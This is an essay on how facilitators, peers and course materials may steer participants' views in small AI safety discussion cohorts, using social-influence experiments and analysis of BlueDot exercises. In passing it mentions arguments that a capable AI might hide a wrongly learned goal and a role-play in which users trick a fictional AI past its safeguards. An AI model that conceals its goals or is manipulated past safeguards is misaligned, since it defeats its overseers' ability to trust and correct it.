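# Facilitator and peer influence in small AI safety discussion cohorts

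## The format of a facilitated AI safety cohort

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many people first meet the subject in a cohort, a fixed group of about five to ten participants who do the same readings and meet regularly to discuss them. A facilitator, usually someone already active in the field, leads the discussions. The organisers give all their cohorts the same curriculum, which consists of readings, exercises and session plans.

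The people who run these courses have views on AI risk, often strong ones, and many participants arrive without settled views. This raises the question of whether, and how, the format moves participants towards the positions of the facilitator or the curriculum. If it does, agreement among newcomers is weaker evidence than it seems that the arguments are good. Very little research has studied AI safety cohorts themselves. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on other small groups, so applying it to these cohorts takes some care.

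### One week

The usual entry point is BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free online course (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can). Each week, a participant spends about three hours alone, reading and writing answers to exercises, then joins a two-hour video call with a facilitator and around eight peers.

AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which a local group runs in person, uses BlueDot's curriculum. The week of 7 December 2026, for example, covers how advanced AI could go badly. The core readings include Holden Karnofsky's "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", a piece on extreme concentration of power and two on biological weapons. Participants then weigh the arguments and form a view.

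The facilitator normally works from prepared prompts. One prompt in Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, an ancestor of most later courses, compares AGI to the arrival of aliens with far better technology, where the outcome would depend on the aliens' goals. Participants say how persuasive they find the comparison. For another prompt, they look for the most plausible ways in which people might never build AGI that transforms the world.

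Outsiders rarely describe these meetings. *The Future Fund Runs Out* (The Yale Herald, 2024) describes one that its reporter attended, though the subject was effective altruism, not AI. An undergraduate leader sat at the head of the table with four fellows, reminded them that the group worked better when everyone did the readings, and opened a discussion guide. The room went silent as the leader asked the questions.

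### Where the format came from

That Yale meeting belongs to an older tradition from which the AI safety cohort descends. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and its student groups teach newcomers through a reading group called an "introductory fellowship". EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* defines it as a six-to-ten-week programme of readings and discussions in groups of three to ten, which many local groups use as an early or middle part of their "funnel", the path from stranger to active member.

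Harvard's group had a fellowship from about 2012 and rebuilt it in 2018 under the name Arete. The new version lasted nine weeks, with an hour of reading a week, a short form to fill in, and an hour's discussion over dinner. Of 45 fellows in the first year, 43 finished and roughly half stayed involved in the club. The organisers gave the materials away, and groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford and elsewhere adopted them. The organisers called the fellowship the main way the club gained members, so the format has been used for recruiting as well as teaching since it took this shape.

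In Cambridge, England, the AI safety community had only a drop-in group where people read a paper and discussed it. Newcomers felt lost and left, and the experts learned little. After a conversation in November 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, each took a cohort of five through it in early 2021. The ten participants led AI safety groups around the world and were meant to facilitate later rounds.

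EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, ran the second round that summer with 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Five facilitators took two cohorts each, so cohorts averaged about five participants. Each cohort met for seven weekly discussions of an hour and a half, with about two hours of reading a week, and participants could then do a four-week project. The organisers ranked applicants by technical skill, career level and prior knowledge of AI safety, and put similar people together. This makes conversation easier, but it probably also makes the facilitator stand out more as the one person who clearly knows more than the rest. The organisers' survey after the course is still one of the few direct measurements of how such a course changes views.

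### The courses in late 2026

The team behind those rounds then founded BlueDot Impact in 2022. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The total is now over 10,000, or 12,000 according to the AGI Strategy page, and includes people who took its biosecurity course. Most of them have taken part since the start of 2025, when BlueDot began running courses monthly.

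AGI Strategy leads to more specialised courses, including BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* and *Frontier AI Governance*. Participants can take any of the three over several weeks or over five or six consecutive days. BlueDot describes the technical course as part of "a talent pipeline, not just a course". While it runs, staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers. Participants who want a job in the field therefore have a practical reason to care about the impression they make.

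*Running Versions of Our Courses* (BlueDot Impact, 2026) allows anyone to reuse BlueDot's reading lists, exercises, discussion documents and facilitator training without asking, provided they credit the source and brand the course as their own. The Montréal group is doing this. A choice that BlueDot's staff make about one week's readings can therefore affect cohorts they don't know about.

Some programmes don't use BlueDot's material. AI Safety Collab, which the European network ENAIS coordinates for local groups, used volunteer facilitators and a different curriculum, the Atlas, in its early 2026 round. ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* puts completion in recent cohorts at 54%, so a survey at the end of such a course could miss nearly half the people who started it. Some university groups have dropped homework. Harvard EA now spends about half of each two-hour fellowship meeting on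 reading, and MIT's student group, MAIA, assigns no work outside meetings, according to its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026).

Lens Academy departs furthest from the 2021 model. An AI tutor questions students one-to-one during the week, and a volunteer "navigator" leads the group discussion. Its founders are unusually direct in saying that misaligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability, pursuing goals its makers did not intend) is the central risk, and they built the course to teach why. The course is still small, with 20 students in its first trial.

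| Course | Length | Work before each meeting | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge, summer 2021 | 7 weeks | about 2 hours | 1.5 hours, about 5 participants |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy | 5 days or 5 weeks | 3 hours | 2 hours, about 8 peers |
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | 6 days or 6 weeks | 2–3 hours | 2 hours, about 8 peers |
| BlueDot Impact, Frontier AI Governance | 6 days or 6 weeks | 4–5 hours | 2 hours, small cohort |
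| AI Safety Montréal | 5 weeks | about 2 hours | 3 hours in person, 10–12 people |
| ENAIS, AI Safety Collab | orientation and 4 weeks | Atlas curriculum | weekly, 5–10 participants |
| MAIA | 8 weeks | none | weekly, small sections |
| Lens Academy, first trial | 7 weeks | readings, videos, AI tutor | weekly, with a navigator |

### What participants disagree about

People in the field call the questions that matter most "cruxes". In *Crux*, Bensinger, Raemon and gjm call one belief a crux for another if changing your mind about the first would change your mind a lot about the second. In a cohort, the second belief is usually a person's overall view of AI risk.

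The most familiar crux is how soon transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. People who expect it within a few years point to the steady growth of computing power and to the share of AI research that AI already does. People who expect it later think that AI gets good at well-defined tasks sooner than it becomes useful in the rest of the economy, where factories, regulators and physical experiments limit the speed of change. Someone who expects it later can accept every other argument on the syllabus and still not see an emergency.

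People also disagree about whether progress will become explosive once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Some argue that thousands of copies of a good AI researcher could do years of work in months, leaving no time to correct mistakes. Others argue that experiments need chips and time no matter how many researchers there are, so progress would speed up without exploding and people would get some warning. Ngo's curriculum paired a reading on the "intelligence explosion" with one by Paul Christiano that describes a catastrophe without one.

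People also disagree about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Pessimists argue that a system trained on exactly the right reward can still learn the wrong goal, and that a capable enough system would hide this. Optimists answer that today's models mostly do what people ask despite lapses, that developers find and fix faults, and that predictions about deceptive superintelligence rest on theory nobody can yet test.

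People who are equally alarmed about AI can still disagree about which danger to prioritize. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might welcome a single, tightly secured government project, while someone who mainly fears a small group seizing power would see that project as the threat. Much the same people also disagree about whether to slow AI development. Supporters say slowing down would allow more time for safety research. Critics say it would let less careful developers take the lead, give too much power to whoever enforces it, and delay real benefits.

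These disagreements are large and persist among informed people. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups mostly differed on which questions would most change their minds. The sceptics tended to want demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and gave theoretical arguments little weight. A cohort that spends its two hours on the questions that matter most to the concerned side may barely discuss a sceptic's reasons.

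### Informational and normative influence

Suppose a participant begins a course thinking transformative AI is forty years away and ends it saying ten. If the participant changed their estimate because the facilitator works in the field and presumably knows about the subject, that is informational influence. If they changed it because everyone else on the call had already said ten and forty had begun to sound naive, that is normative influence, which means agreeing to be accepted or to avoid disapproval.

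The distinction between informational and normative influence dates to Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They defined informational influence as influence to accept what another person provides "as evidence about reality", and normative influence as influence to conform to another's positive expectations. They noted that the two usually occur together.

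Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 New York students to match the length of a line to one of three others, an easy task. Each student also learned the answers of three supposed participants, who unanimously gave the same wrong answer on most trials. Students who sat face to face with three accomplices went along with the wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer and saw lights representing the others' answers made 5.92 such errors. The average rose to 12.47 when students in the same partitioned setup were told that they were a group competing with other groups for theatre tickets. In an earlier study by Solomon Asch, people judging the lines alone averaged less than one error.

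So something like informational influence persists when students are separated by a partition, although some had not realized they were anonymous. The more interesting result for cohorts is that a slight shared stake doubled the errors to 12.47, even though nobody was watching the students more closely than before. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others.

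It is hard to say how far this carries over to cohorts. Two differences suggest that cohorts leave more room for influence than the laboratory did. Cohort members spend weeks together, whereas these students were strangers, and members cannot check a crux by looking at it, as the students could with a line. Deutsch and Gerard found somewhat more errors when students judged the lines from memory, which fits their hypothesis that uncertain people are easier to influence. But cohort participants can ask others for their reasons, which the students could not do. Deutsch and Gerard also proposed, without data, that people give less weight to others' judgements as evidence when those others seem just as unsure as they are. If so, the views of peers who have done the same three hours of reading should count for less as evidence than the facilitator's.

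### Compliance and acceptance

The reason a person agrees is separate from whether they believe what they say. Compliance is agreeing only in public, while acceptance is coming to hold the view privately. A participant who announces in week four that alignment now looks very hard will say the same to a sceptical friend a month later if they have accepted the view. If they were only complying, they will abandon it around the time the call ends.

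The psychologist Herbert Kelman showed early on that outward agreement and attitude change don't always go together. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recounts an experiment in which twelve- and thirteen-year-olds received a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Some had strong instructions and a guaranteed reward for agreeing with the message, while others had much more freedom. The pressured pupils conformed more in their essays, but the freer pupils changed their attitudes more, as measured by questionnaires before and after. If cohorts work the same way, a facilitator who pushes hard might get more agreement in the meeting but less afterwards.

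The textbook view, as given in the chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, is that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance. The link between normative influence and compliance is less certain, because Kelman came to think there was something between compliance and acceptance, which he called identification. In identification, a person adopts a view because it goes with a relationship or role they value, and sincerely believes it for as long as that relationship is on their mind.

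Kelman studied attitude change in Black college freshmen who heard recorded interviews about the 1954 Supreme Court ruling on school segregation. When the speaker had power over rewards, students' attitudes changed only while the speaker could see their answers (compliance). When the speaker was attractive, the change showed only while students had the speaker in mind (identification). When the speaker was credible, it showed regardless of either condition. For someone who joins a cohort hoping to become "an AI safety person", identification seems at least as likely as compliance, and it would be harder to spot because the person isn't pretending.

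### How a view can move

Several features of a cohort can influence participants' views. The facilitator may state an opinion, or participants may guess it from which answers get a follow-up question. The curriculum determines which arguments newcomers meet first and which never come up. Learning that five of the seven people in a group expect AGI by 2030 can shift a participant's view before any of the five has given a reason. Their reasons can also persuade, as a course intends, but the mix of arguments people hear depends on who is in the group. Because the same people keep meeting, a view that someone tried out in week one may be the group's starting point by week five. Intensive courses fit the same number of meetings into a single week, which leaves much less time between meetings to talk to anyone outside the group.

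## Opinions expressed by the facilitator

A facilitator can influence a cohort most directly by saying what they think. Nobody appears to have tested this in an AI safety course, for example by having some facilitators share their views while others kept quiet. Political scientists have tested something similar because they worry about the same influence in deliberative democracy, in which small groups of citizens discuss a public question and then help to decide it. Each group has a moderator, who does much the same job as a facilitator and ideally stays neutral.

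### The Yale experiment

In autumn 2007, the 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale got to choose some of their own coursework. They could write either three short papers or one short paper and an eight-page one. They could also choose between a single exam on the whole course and a midterm followed by a final on the later lectures. The majority's choice would bind everyone, so the students had good reason to care. They did not know that they were taking part in an experiment, which Spada and Vreeland (2013) describe in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*

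Spada and Vreeland randomly divided the students into 24 groups of four to six. Each student first recorded their preferences confidentially. Each group then discussed the papers for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, and did the same for the exams. For each discussion, the moderator, a graduate student, was randomly assigned to stay neutral or argue for one of the options.

Partisan moderators read out three short statements, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. Otherwise they could only nod at points that supported their side and shake their heads at points against it. Neutral moderators introduced the options and closed the discussion without giving an opinion or reacting to what students said.

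The moderators' statements were mild. A moderator arguing for the long paper opened with a "little tip" from experience that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of writing, and that the short paper could serve as a draft of the long one. Halfway through, the moderator said that a long paper would help students master a topic before the exam, and at the end that learning to expand a draft would be useful for the senior essay. Moderators arguing for the short paper made similar points about saving time, preparing for the exam and learning to be brief. Spada and Vreeland based the scripts on information that the professor had already given the whole class, so the moderators had no special knowledge to offer.

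| Discussion | Moderator's position | Students | Favoured the less popular option beforehand | Voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Neutral | 41 | 8 | 7 (17%) |
| Papers | For the popular option (three short papers) | 34 | 4 | 1 (3%) |
| Papers | For the less popular option (one long paper) | 32 | 4 | 12 (37.5%) |
| Exams | Neutral | 49 | 5 | 3 (6%) |
| Exams | For the popular option (midterm and final) | 31 | 4 | 0 |
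| Exams | For the less popular option (one cumulative exam) | 27 | 1 | 5 (18.5%) |

Before the discussion, most students preferred the three short papers to the long one. The long paper got 17% of the vote in groups with a neutral moderator and 37.5% in groups whose moderator argued for it, a difference of about 20 percentage points. The latter groups had started with slightly fewer supporters of the long paper, and the effect rose to 23 points when Spada and Vreeland adjusted for students' initial preferences.

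Moderators who argued for the popular short papers raised those papers' share of the vote by 14 points, from 83% to 97%. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because it shrank to 7 points after the same adjustment and could easily be chance at that size. Moderators also had little room to increase a share that was already 83%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they are better at promoting unpopular views than popular ones.

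The discussion of exams had similar results. Moderators who argued for the unpopular cumulative exam cut support for the alternative by about 20 points, though some of the students they influenced became indifferent instead of switching sides. Moderators who argued for the popular option had no clear effect. Spada and Vreeland give less weight to this second discussion because the first one could have affected it.

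The direction of the effect, which was the same in both discussions, is more trustworthy than its size. The 20-point estimate for the long paper had a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 41 points, and even that is probably too narrow. Only about seven groups had a moderator who argued for the long paper, and students who have just spent 15 minutes trying to persuade one another are not independent cases. Spada and Vreeland did not correct for this, reasoning that they had formed the groups at random, but members of a random group still influence one another once they start talking. With a longer list of controls, the estimate jumped to 57 points, which mostly shows how unstable it is.

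Spada and Vreeland also randomly chose some groups in which every student had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice, and each turn had a time limit. Support for the long paper was 17 points higher in these groups, whatever the moderator did. Spada and Vreeland think the rule protected the minority. It had no clear effect in the discussion of exams, possibly because so few students were in the minority there. It also didn't measurably weaken the moderators' influence, although 24 groups are too few to rule out such an effect.

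### Endorsement, argument and lasting belief

A partisan moderator gave students a reason to prefer one option and also let them know that the moderator preferred it. Spada and Vreeland say that their design cannot separate the effects of the two. The difference matters a great deal for a cohort. Students who were persuaded by the reasons were arguably just learning, since another student or a reading could equally have supplied the same arguments, while students who were persuaded by the endorsement were responding to who was speaking.

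*When leaders are in the numerical majority or minority* provides some evidence on endorsement alone. In its two experiments, participants read about a team solving a problem. The scenarios varied whether a majority or a minority of the team supported a solution, and whether the leader supported it too. Participants rated a solution more highly when the leader and the majority both supported it than when only one of them did. They rated a minority's solution no higher when the leader supported it, and sometimes lower.

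If real discussions work like these scenarios, a bare endorsement would have done little for the unpopular long paper at Yale, and the moderators' arguments probably deserve most of the credit. This conclusion is tentative because reading about a fictional leader is very different from sitting at a table with a real one. The experiments also suggest that a facilitator's endorsement could matter most when a cohort already leans the facilitator's way, as many AI safety cohorts probably do, given who signs up.

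The moderators also read their third statement after time had run out, and students voted immediately afterwards, so no one could reply. A facilitator who ends a session by summing up what the group has learned has a similar advantage.

Because the ballot was secret, students had no need to vote a certain way to please the moderator. They were also choosing work that they would have to do themselves. This looks more like acceptance than compliance, at least for the few minutes between the discussion and the vote. But Spada and Vreeland did not ask students later whether they still preferred the long paper. A preference about coursework also isn't quite a belief, and deciding that a long paper would suit you better is a much smaller step than deciding that AI might kill everyone.

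It is unclear whether a facilitator's opinions would have more or less effect in an AI safety cohort than in the Yale study. They might have more because newcomers to AI safety often know little about it, whereas the Yale students understood the choice they faced. Research on persuasion suggests that motivated people who understand a subject are harder to persuade. The scripts also restricted the Yale moderators, some of whom complained of feeling paralysed, while a facilitator can answer objections, tell stories and return to a point the following week. The opinions might have less effect because the Yale moderators made three statements in only 15 minutes, and peers in a two-hour session have far more time to disagree with the facilitator. People may also hold views about the future of humanity more firmly than views about term papers.

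### Leaders with real opinions

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied leaders with opinions of their own, whereas the Yale moderators read out opinions assigned to them. Citizens of São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off west Africa, met in groups to discuss the country's economic priorities. The organisers selected the leaders at random from a pool of public officials and civil society figures, and gave some of them more than one group, so the researchers could compare groups that shared a leader with groups that did not. According to Spada and Vreeland's summary of the study, differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

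That means groups with the same leader resembled one another much more than chance would predict, not that leaders supplied a third of anyone's opinion. A leader could produce this pattern by running meetings in a distinctive way, without pulling anyone towards their own views. Humphreys and colleagues also found that opinions moved in the leader's direction, but they recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, when the groups might already have influenced them. Spada and Vreeland doubt that this happened, because such leaders would have to be both highly influential and highly malleable. But even a leader who wasn't very malleable could drift a little towards what their group had just decided, which would make the match between their views and the group's look closer than it was.

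Moderators seem to have more influence when participants see them as more expert. Spada and Vreeland report that J. Y. Park found this in a 2012 laboratory experiment adapted from the Yale design. At Yale, the moderators were graduate students who had never set course requirements and had no power over grades. Spada and Vreeland didn't think the undergraduates saw them as experts, but couldn't rule it out. In an AI safety cohort, the facilitator is usually an expert compared with the participants, and the participants know this.

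The timing of an opinion also matters. In *The Effects of Timing of Leaders' Opinions on Problem-Solving Groups* (Anderson and Balzer, 1991), 19 teams of university residence staff worked on two typical residence hall problems. Some leaders gave their opinion as soon as the team had heard the problem, while others waited until later in the discussion. Teams whose leaders waited came up with significantly more solutions, and raters judged those solutions more feasible and more likely to be adopted.

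Anderson and Balzer measured how many ideas groups produced, not whether members came to agree with the leader. In a cohort, the ideas that go unspoken would include objections. If a facilitator opens a session by saying that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2030, a participant who had been about to mention chip shortages or slow regulators may decide not to. The rest of the group then doesn't hear those objections, and the discussion becomes more one-sided even if the facilitator persuades no one.

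### Who facilitates an AI safety cohort

According to BlueDot Impact's current recruitment page, *Facilitate our courses*, facilitators should know much more about the subject than the curriculum covers, have experience in research, governance or building up the field, and be "mission-driven". BlueDot tells applicants that they will be developing "the talent that will determine whether humanity successfully navigates AGI". It likes to see public writing on AI safety, a strong network in the field, and signs that others seek out the applicant's opinions.

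Someone who knew the research well but thought the danger was exaggerated would meet the expertise requirement, though they would probably struggle with the commitment requirement. BlueDot used to ask for less. An earlier recruitment page, on its AI Safety Fundamentals site, required familiarity with the curriculum and some previous work in a relevant area, such as machine learning, public policy or corporate governance. A sympathetic outsider could have met those requirements, but the current ones favour people already in the field.

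BlueDot pays facilitators $250 a session, for about three hours of preparation and two of discussion, and $150 a session for each additional group. A facilitator who leads one AGI Strategy cohort through its five sessions therefore earns $1,250, regardless of what the participants end up believing.

BlueDot also wants facilitators to scout for talent, and pays them $50 for each one-to-one mentoring call with a "standout" participant, up to four per group. The fee covers the call, any introductions that follow and a short report. BlueDot says these calls feed directly into its talent pipeline. Its cohorts have six to ten members, so a facilitator can hold paid calls with at most 40% to two-thirds of the group, depending on its size.

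Some facilitators have had a much wider reach. In 2024, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* advertised a role leading five to ten cohorts of six to eight students, or 30 to 80 people in a single round. Teaching fellows would also hold one-to-one calls and help improve the curriculum and session plans. BlueDot reasoned that people who lead several groups teach better and give more useful feedback. If one fellow has an unusual view about how fast AI will improve, for example, dozens of participants could encounter it in both discussions and course materials.

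### Why this could raise both kinds of influence

The facilitator's expertise makes informational influence more likely. Participants who have read about a subject for a few hours have good reason to listen to someone who has worked on it for years. Park's result suggests that they will, as does Kelman's result for credible speakers.

Normative influence is more likely because participants who want a job in the field may suspect that agreeing with the facilitator will help them get a mentoring call or an introduction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their work without ever leaving it. In such a community, the good opinion of one well-connected person can matter a lot to a participant's career, which strengthens the incentive to agree.

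The São Tomé leaders included public officials, and Spada saw moderators go much further at budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where they warned participants that anyone who criticised the city government would get no city money for their projects. Nothing suggests that AI safety facilitators threaten anyone, but they have more to give or withhold than the Yale moderators, who shifted votes without any such power.

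However, many participants already have careers and only want to understand the subject, so the facilitator has little that they need. A facilitator looking for future researchers may also be more impressed by a sharp objection than by agreement. An ambitious participant who realises this might pretend to be sceptical. That would still be normative influence, but it wouldn't move the cohort towards the facilitator's views, and the facilitator might find it hard to tell the pretence from real doubt.

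Nobody has measured how often any of this happens. BlueDot's page shows that the incentives exist. To find out whether participants respond to them, one could ask participants for their views in private and compare the answers with what they say on calls.

### When deferring is reasonable

Influence is not always a fault, because people who know little about a subject usually do well to give weight to someone who knows a lot. A participant who ignored the facilitator's expertise altogether would be making a mistake. Whether deference is a problem depends on which questions participants defer on, and how far.

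Writers in the effective altruism movement have argued for years about when to defer to others. *Deference Culture in EA* gives the example of John, who has read one book on effective altruism, is settled in a career and doesn't plan to study the subject deeply. He wants his donations to save lives and reduce pain, so he gives 10% of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Choosing charities on his own would take a lot of time and probably lead to a worse choice. The essay adds that deferring makes less sense on how to weigh higher incomes against saved lives, because experts are much less sure about that.

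In a cohort, this would mean that participants defer to the facilitator about what an experiment found, how a training method works, or whether researchers have already answered an objection. They would defer much less about when transformative AI will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues found that informed people disagree greatly about those questions, so if participants did defer, their answers would depend heavily on which expert led the call.

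*Ingroup Deference* argues that people who have followed how a community's thinking developed have inside knowledge of why it came to hold its views, and can reasonably trust it more than a stranger would. It gives Covid and AI progress as examples of issues on which effective altruists were arguably ahead of others. The argument is good for people who have watched the community get things right and wrong over several years, but weaker for a newcomer in week two, who knows about the field's track record mostly from the course itself.

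Selection is a more serious problem. *large epistemological concerns i should maybe have about ea* compares AI safety to cryptocurrency. People who work in crypto have thought about it far more than most of us, but they also liked the idea to begin with, so an outsider can learn little from their enthusiasm. The author would prefer to defer to smart, ethical people who had taken a large bribe to think hard about crypto, whether or not they believed in it. Similarly, someone who finds talk of AI catastrophe silly is unlikely to spend years on it and then volunteer to lead a cohort.

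As an invented example, suppose that well-informed people who study the case for AI risk end up convinced 80% of the time if the case is sound and 30% of the time if it isn't. A participant who gives the case a 50% chance of being sound should move to about 73% after learning that a randomly chosen expert is convinced. But if the course hires only people who are convinced, the facilitator would be convinced whether or not the case was sound, so learning the facilitator's opinion should leave the participant at 50%.

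Real hiring isn't that strict. BlueDot asks for commitment to its mission, not for any particular estimate of the risk, and facilitators surely differ among themselves. The problem also affects sceptics, because people who dismiss AI risk early on rarely study it long enough to test their first impression. But the example shows why a facilitator's overall verdict is weak evidence, since the course would probably not have chosen them without it. Their knowledge and reasons are still useful because participants can examine them directly.

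BlueDot could fairly reply that it doesn't want facilitators to give verdicts. On the same recruitment page, it seeks "masters of the Socratic method", who lead by asking penetrating questions, and rules out people who prefer to lecture. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues (2009) in which moderators kept their views to themselves, and groups ended up with much the same policy views whether their moderators were active or passive. This is some evidence that facilitators who withhold their opinions can lead a discussion actively without steering it toward a particular view.

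However, the Yale moderators didn't lecture either. They spoke three times, briefly, and otherwise let the students talk. A facilitator who asks questions for most of two hours can easily say as much in passing. BlueDot also wants its facilitators to challenge participants' thinking, which is difficult to do without revealing a view. Even a facilitator who never gives an opinion on a call may have given plenty elsewhere, since BlueDot looks for people who write publicly about AI safety, and participants can look up those opinions before the first meeting. At Yale, some moderators had instructions to say that they had no preference about the exams if anyone asked, but no one did.

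## The choice of readings, questions and exercises

Organisers can influence participants even when the facilitator keeps every opinion private, because they have usually chosen the readings, the discussion questions and how long the group spends on each question. One way is through framing, which means shaping a judgement by the wording of a question or the considerations given prominence. Their choices can also set the agenda, by determining which questions participants spend time on and so come to see as important.

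Framing can change people's answers a lot even when it gives them no new information. *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, 2004) describes a survey experiment in which interviewers asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a political rally. 85% were in favour when the question began with the importance of free speech, but only 45% were when it began with the risk of violence. Respondents presumably knew that both considerations applied, but the wording drew their attention to one of them.

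In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder showed that television news can have an agenda-setting effect. Residents of New Haven watched the evening news for a week without knowing that the researchers had edited it. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences came to rate defence as a more important national problem, and extra stories about pollution had a similar effect. Extra stories about inflation did not, probably because viewers already thought it was very important.

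Nobody appears to have run either kind of experiment in an AI safety course, but organisers publish enough of their materials to show where such effects could arise.

### Two exercises from 2024

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) scheduled the meetings of its March 2024 course on AI alignment almost minute by minute. Facilitators copied the activities into a shared document, where participants typed their answers into tables. BlueDot replaced the plan with a new version that June.

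The first full session included a 45-minute role-play about the arrival of transformative AI. A secretive company, Agentia AI, has built a system that can do many remote jobs, and could run millions of copies of it for a fraction of what human workers cost. The system usually does what people want, but users can trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Agentia will release it in 24 hours. Only the company and the cohort know this, and the cohort has to agree on a plan.

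Participants had a lot of freedom in what to plan. The prompts asked about good and bad effects of the release, in the short and long term, and BlueDot wanted facilitators to have participants debate the pros and cons of one another's ideas. A cohort could have decided that the release would do more good than harm and that Agentia should be left alone. But no one could argue within the exercise that such a system was decades away, or that businesses would take years to adopt it. One prompt asked who could stop the release, but none asked who might help it go well.

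Once the group had a plan, the facilitator revealed some "breaking news". The cohort had warned world leaders, who took the warning seriously but could not act in time. Within hours of the release, North Korea had stolen the model and was threatening to cause serious harm with it unless the United States helped it expand its nuclear weapons programme. The leaders now wanted the cohort's advice. The news was the same whatever the cohort had decided, so a group that had chosen to leave Agentia alone would be told that it had raised the alarm and that the alarm was justified.

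Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll found that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election gave Carter better odds than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Acting out a premise doesn't always have this effect, since people who take part in a fire drill don't usually conclude that the building is likely to burn down. But the Agentia exercise could affect participants' expectations about AI in this way, especially in the first week, when many of them have few other expectations to go on.

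The second session began with a fairer exercise. Participants had five minutes to vote on six statements, with their names beside their votes, and BlueDot encouraged them to answer instinctively. Whether showing names invites conformity is a separate question. They then spent ten minutes in pairs working out why they had voted differently, and 15 minutes discussing the statements as a whole group.

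| Statement, in brief | What agreeing usually suggests | What a voter has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI will arrive within 15 years | Concern | Very little; people who think it will never arrive can disagree |
| It will be similar to existing technology | Could go either way | That it will arrive |
| We won't hand over control to systems we don't understand | Reassurance | Very little |
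| AIs will compete with humans for resources | Concern | Very little; people who think AIs won't have aims of their own can disagree |
| Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs | Reassurance | That there will be bad AIs |
| We must "solve" moral philosophy to align AI with human values | Concern about the difficulty | That aligning AI with human values is the goal |

Two of the six are common reasons for not worrying, in words an optimist might use. Participants could reject any of them, and the facilitator could add two more columns for questions the group had raised. At the end, participants wrote down whether they had changed their minds about anything or become more confident. This is much closer to an open discussion than the role-play is.

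It is limited more by its choice of topics than by its wording. None of the six asked about the benefits of AI, the drawbacks of delaying it, the harm it already does or the likelihood of a catastrophe. A participant who thought one of these was the most important question could only have raised it in an optional column.

Later in the same session, participants taught each other about real cases of AI systems misbehaving and classified each as outer misalignment (the developers specified the wrong goal) or inner misalignment (the system learned a different goal from the one they specified). These concepts are useful, but a participant who thought one of the cases was an ordinary software fault would have had to object to the categories to say so. From the third session, the course moved on to methods, such as training models on human feedback and studying their internal workings, and the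 seventh session was about contributing to alignment. Participants who were still unsure in week three whether there was much of a problem would have found few later activities that addressed that question.

### What has changed by 2026

BlueDot's present courses cover different subjects, so any comparison with 2024 is rough. In the session documents that cohorts now use, participants write what they learned and what they still wonder about before the meeting starts, which gives them more control over the agenda. A guide for new facilitators on BlueDot Impact's blog, written by a facilitator with a background in biosecurity, recommends that facilitators fill those sections in advance with interesting quotations and their own questions. It also recommends writing out the "correct" answer to each exercise, as a benchmark that makes it easier to challenge what participants say. That is good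 preparation, but a facilitator who does this will probably challenge answers less often when they match the prepared ones.

The outline of AGI Strategy now makes more room for disagreement. BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future* shows that in the spring, participants mapped the possible threats, chose from four to study (power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure), and then learned about three layers of defence. No topic heading mentioned objections. By September, BlueDot Impact had added topics called "Examining the objections", "Pacing and alternative strategies" and "Your assessment of the situation". Participants reach the objections in the fourth of five units, after a whole unit on how AI could cause harm. By then they have spent hours on the dangers, and the Iyengar experiment gives some reason to think this order matters.

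BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* outlines the Frontier AI Governance course. One unit is about contested questions, and another includes activities called "Face off" and "Argue it out (with yourself)". One of the contested questions is when, "if ever", anyone should slow frontier development, and who should do it. The words "if ever" make the question easy for an opponent of slowing down to answer.

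The written exercise that ends the same course, BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, is more mixed. Participants write down what they now believe, including what they believe less strongly than they did a few weeks earlier, and name two or three uncertainties that would change their view of what to do. They also ask their group for the strongest argument against their plan, such as that the work isn't important. These questions are good for finding out whether someone has really thought about the subject.

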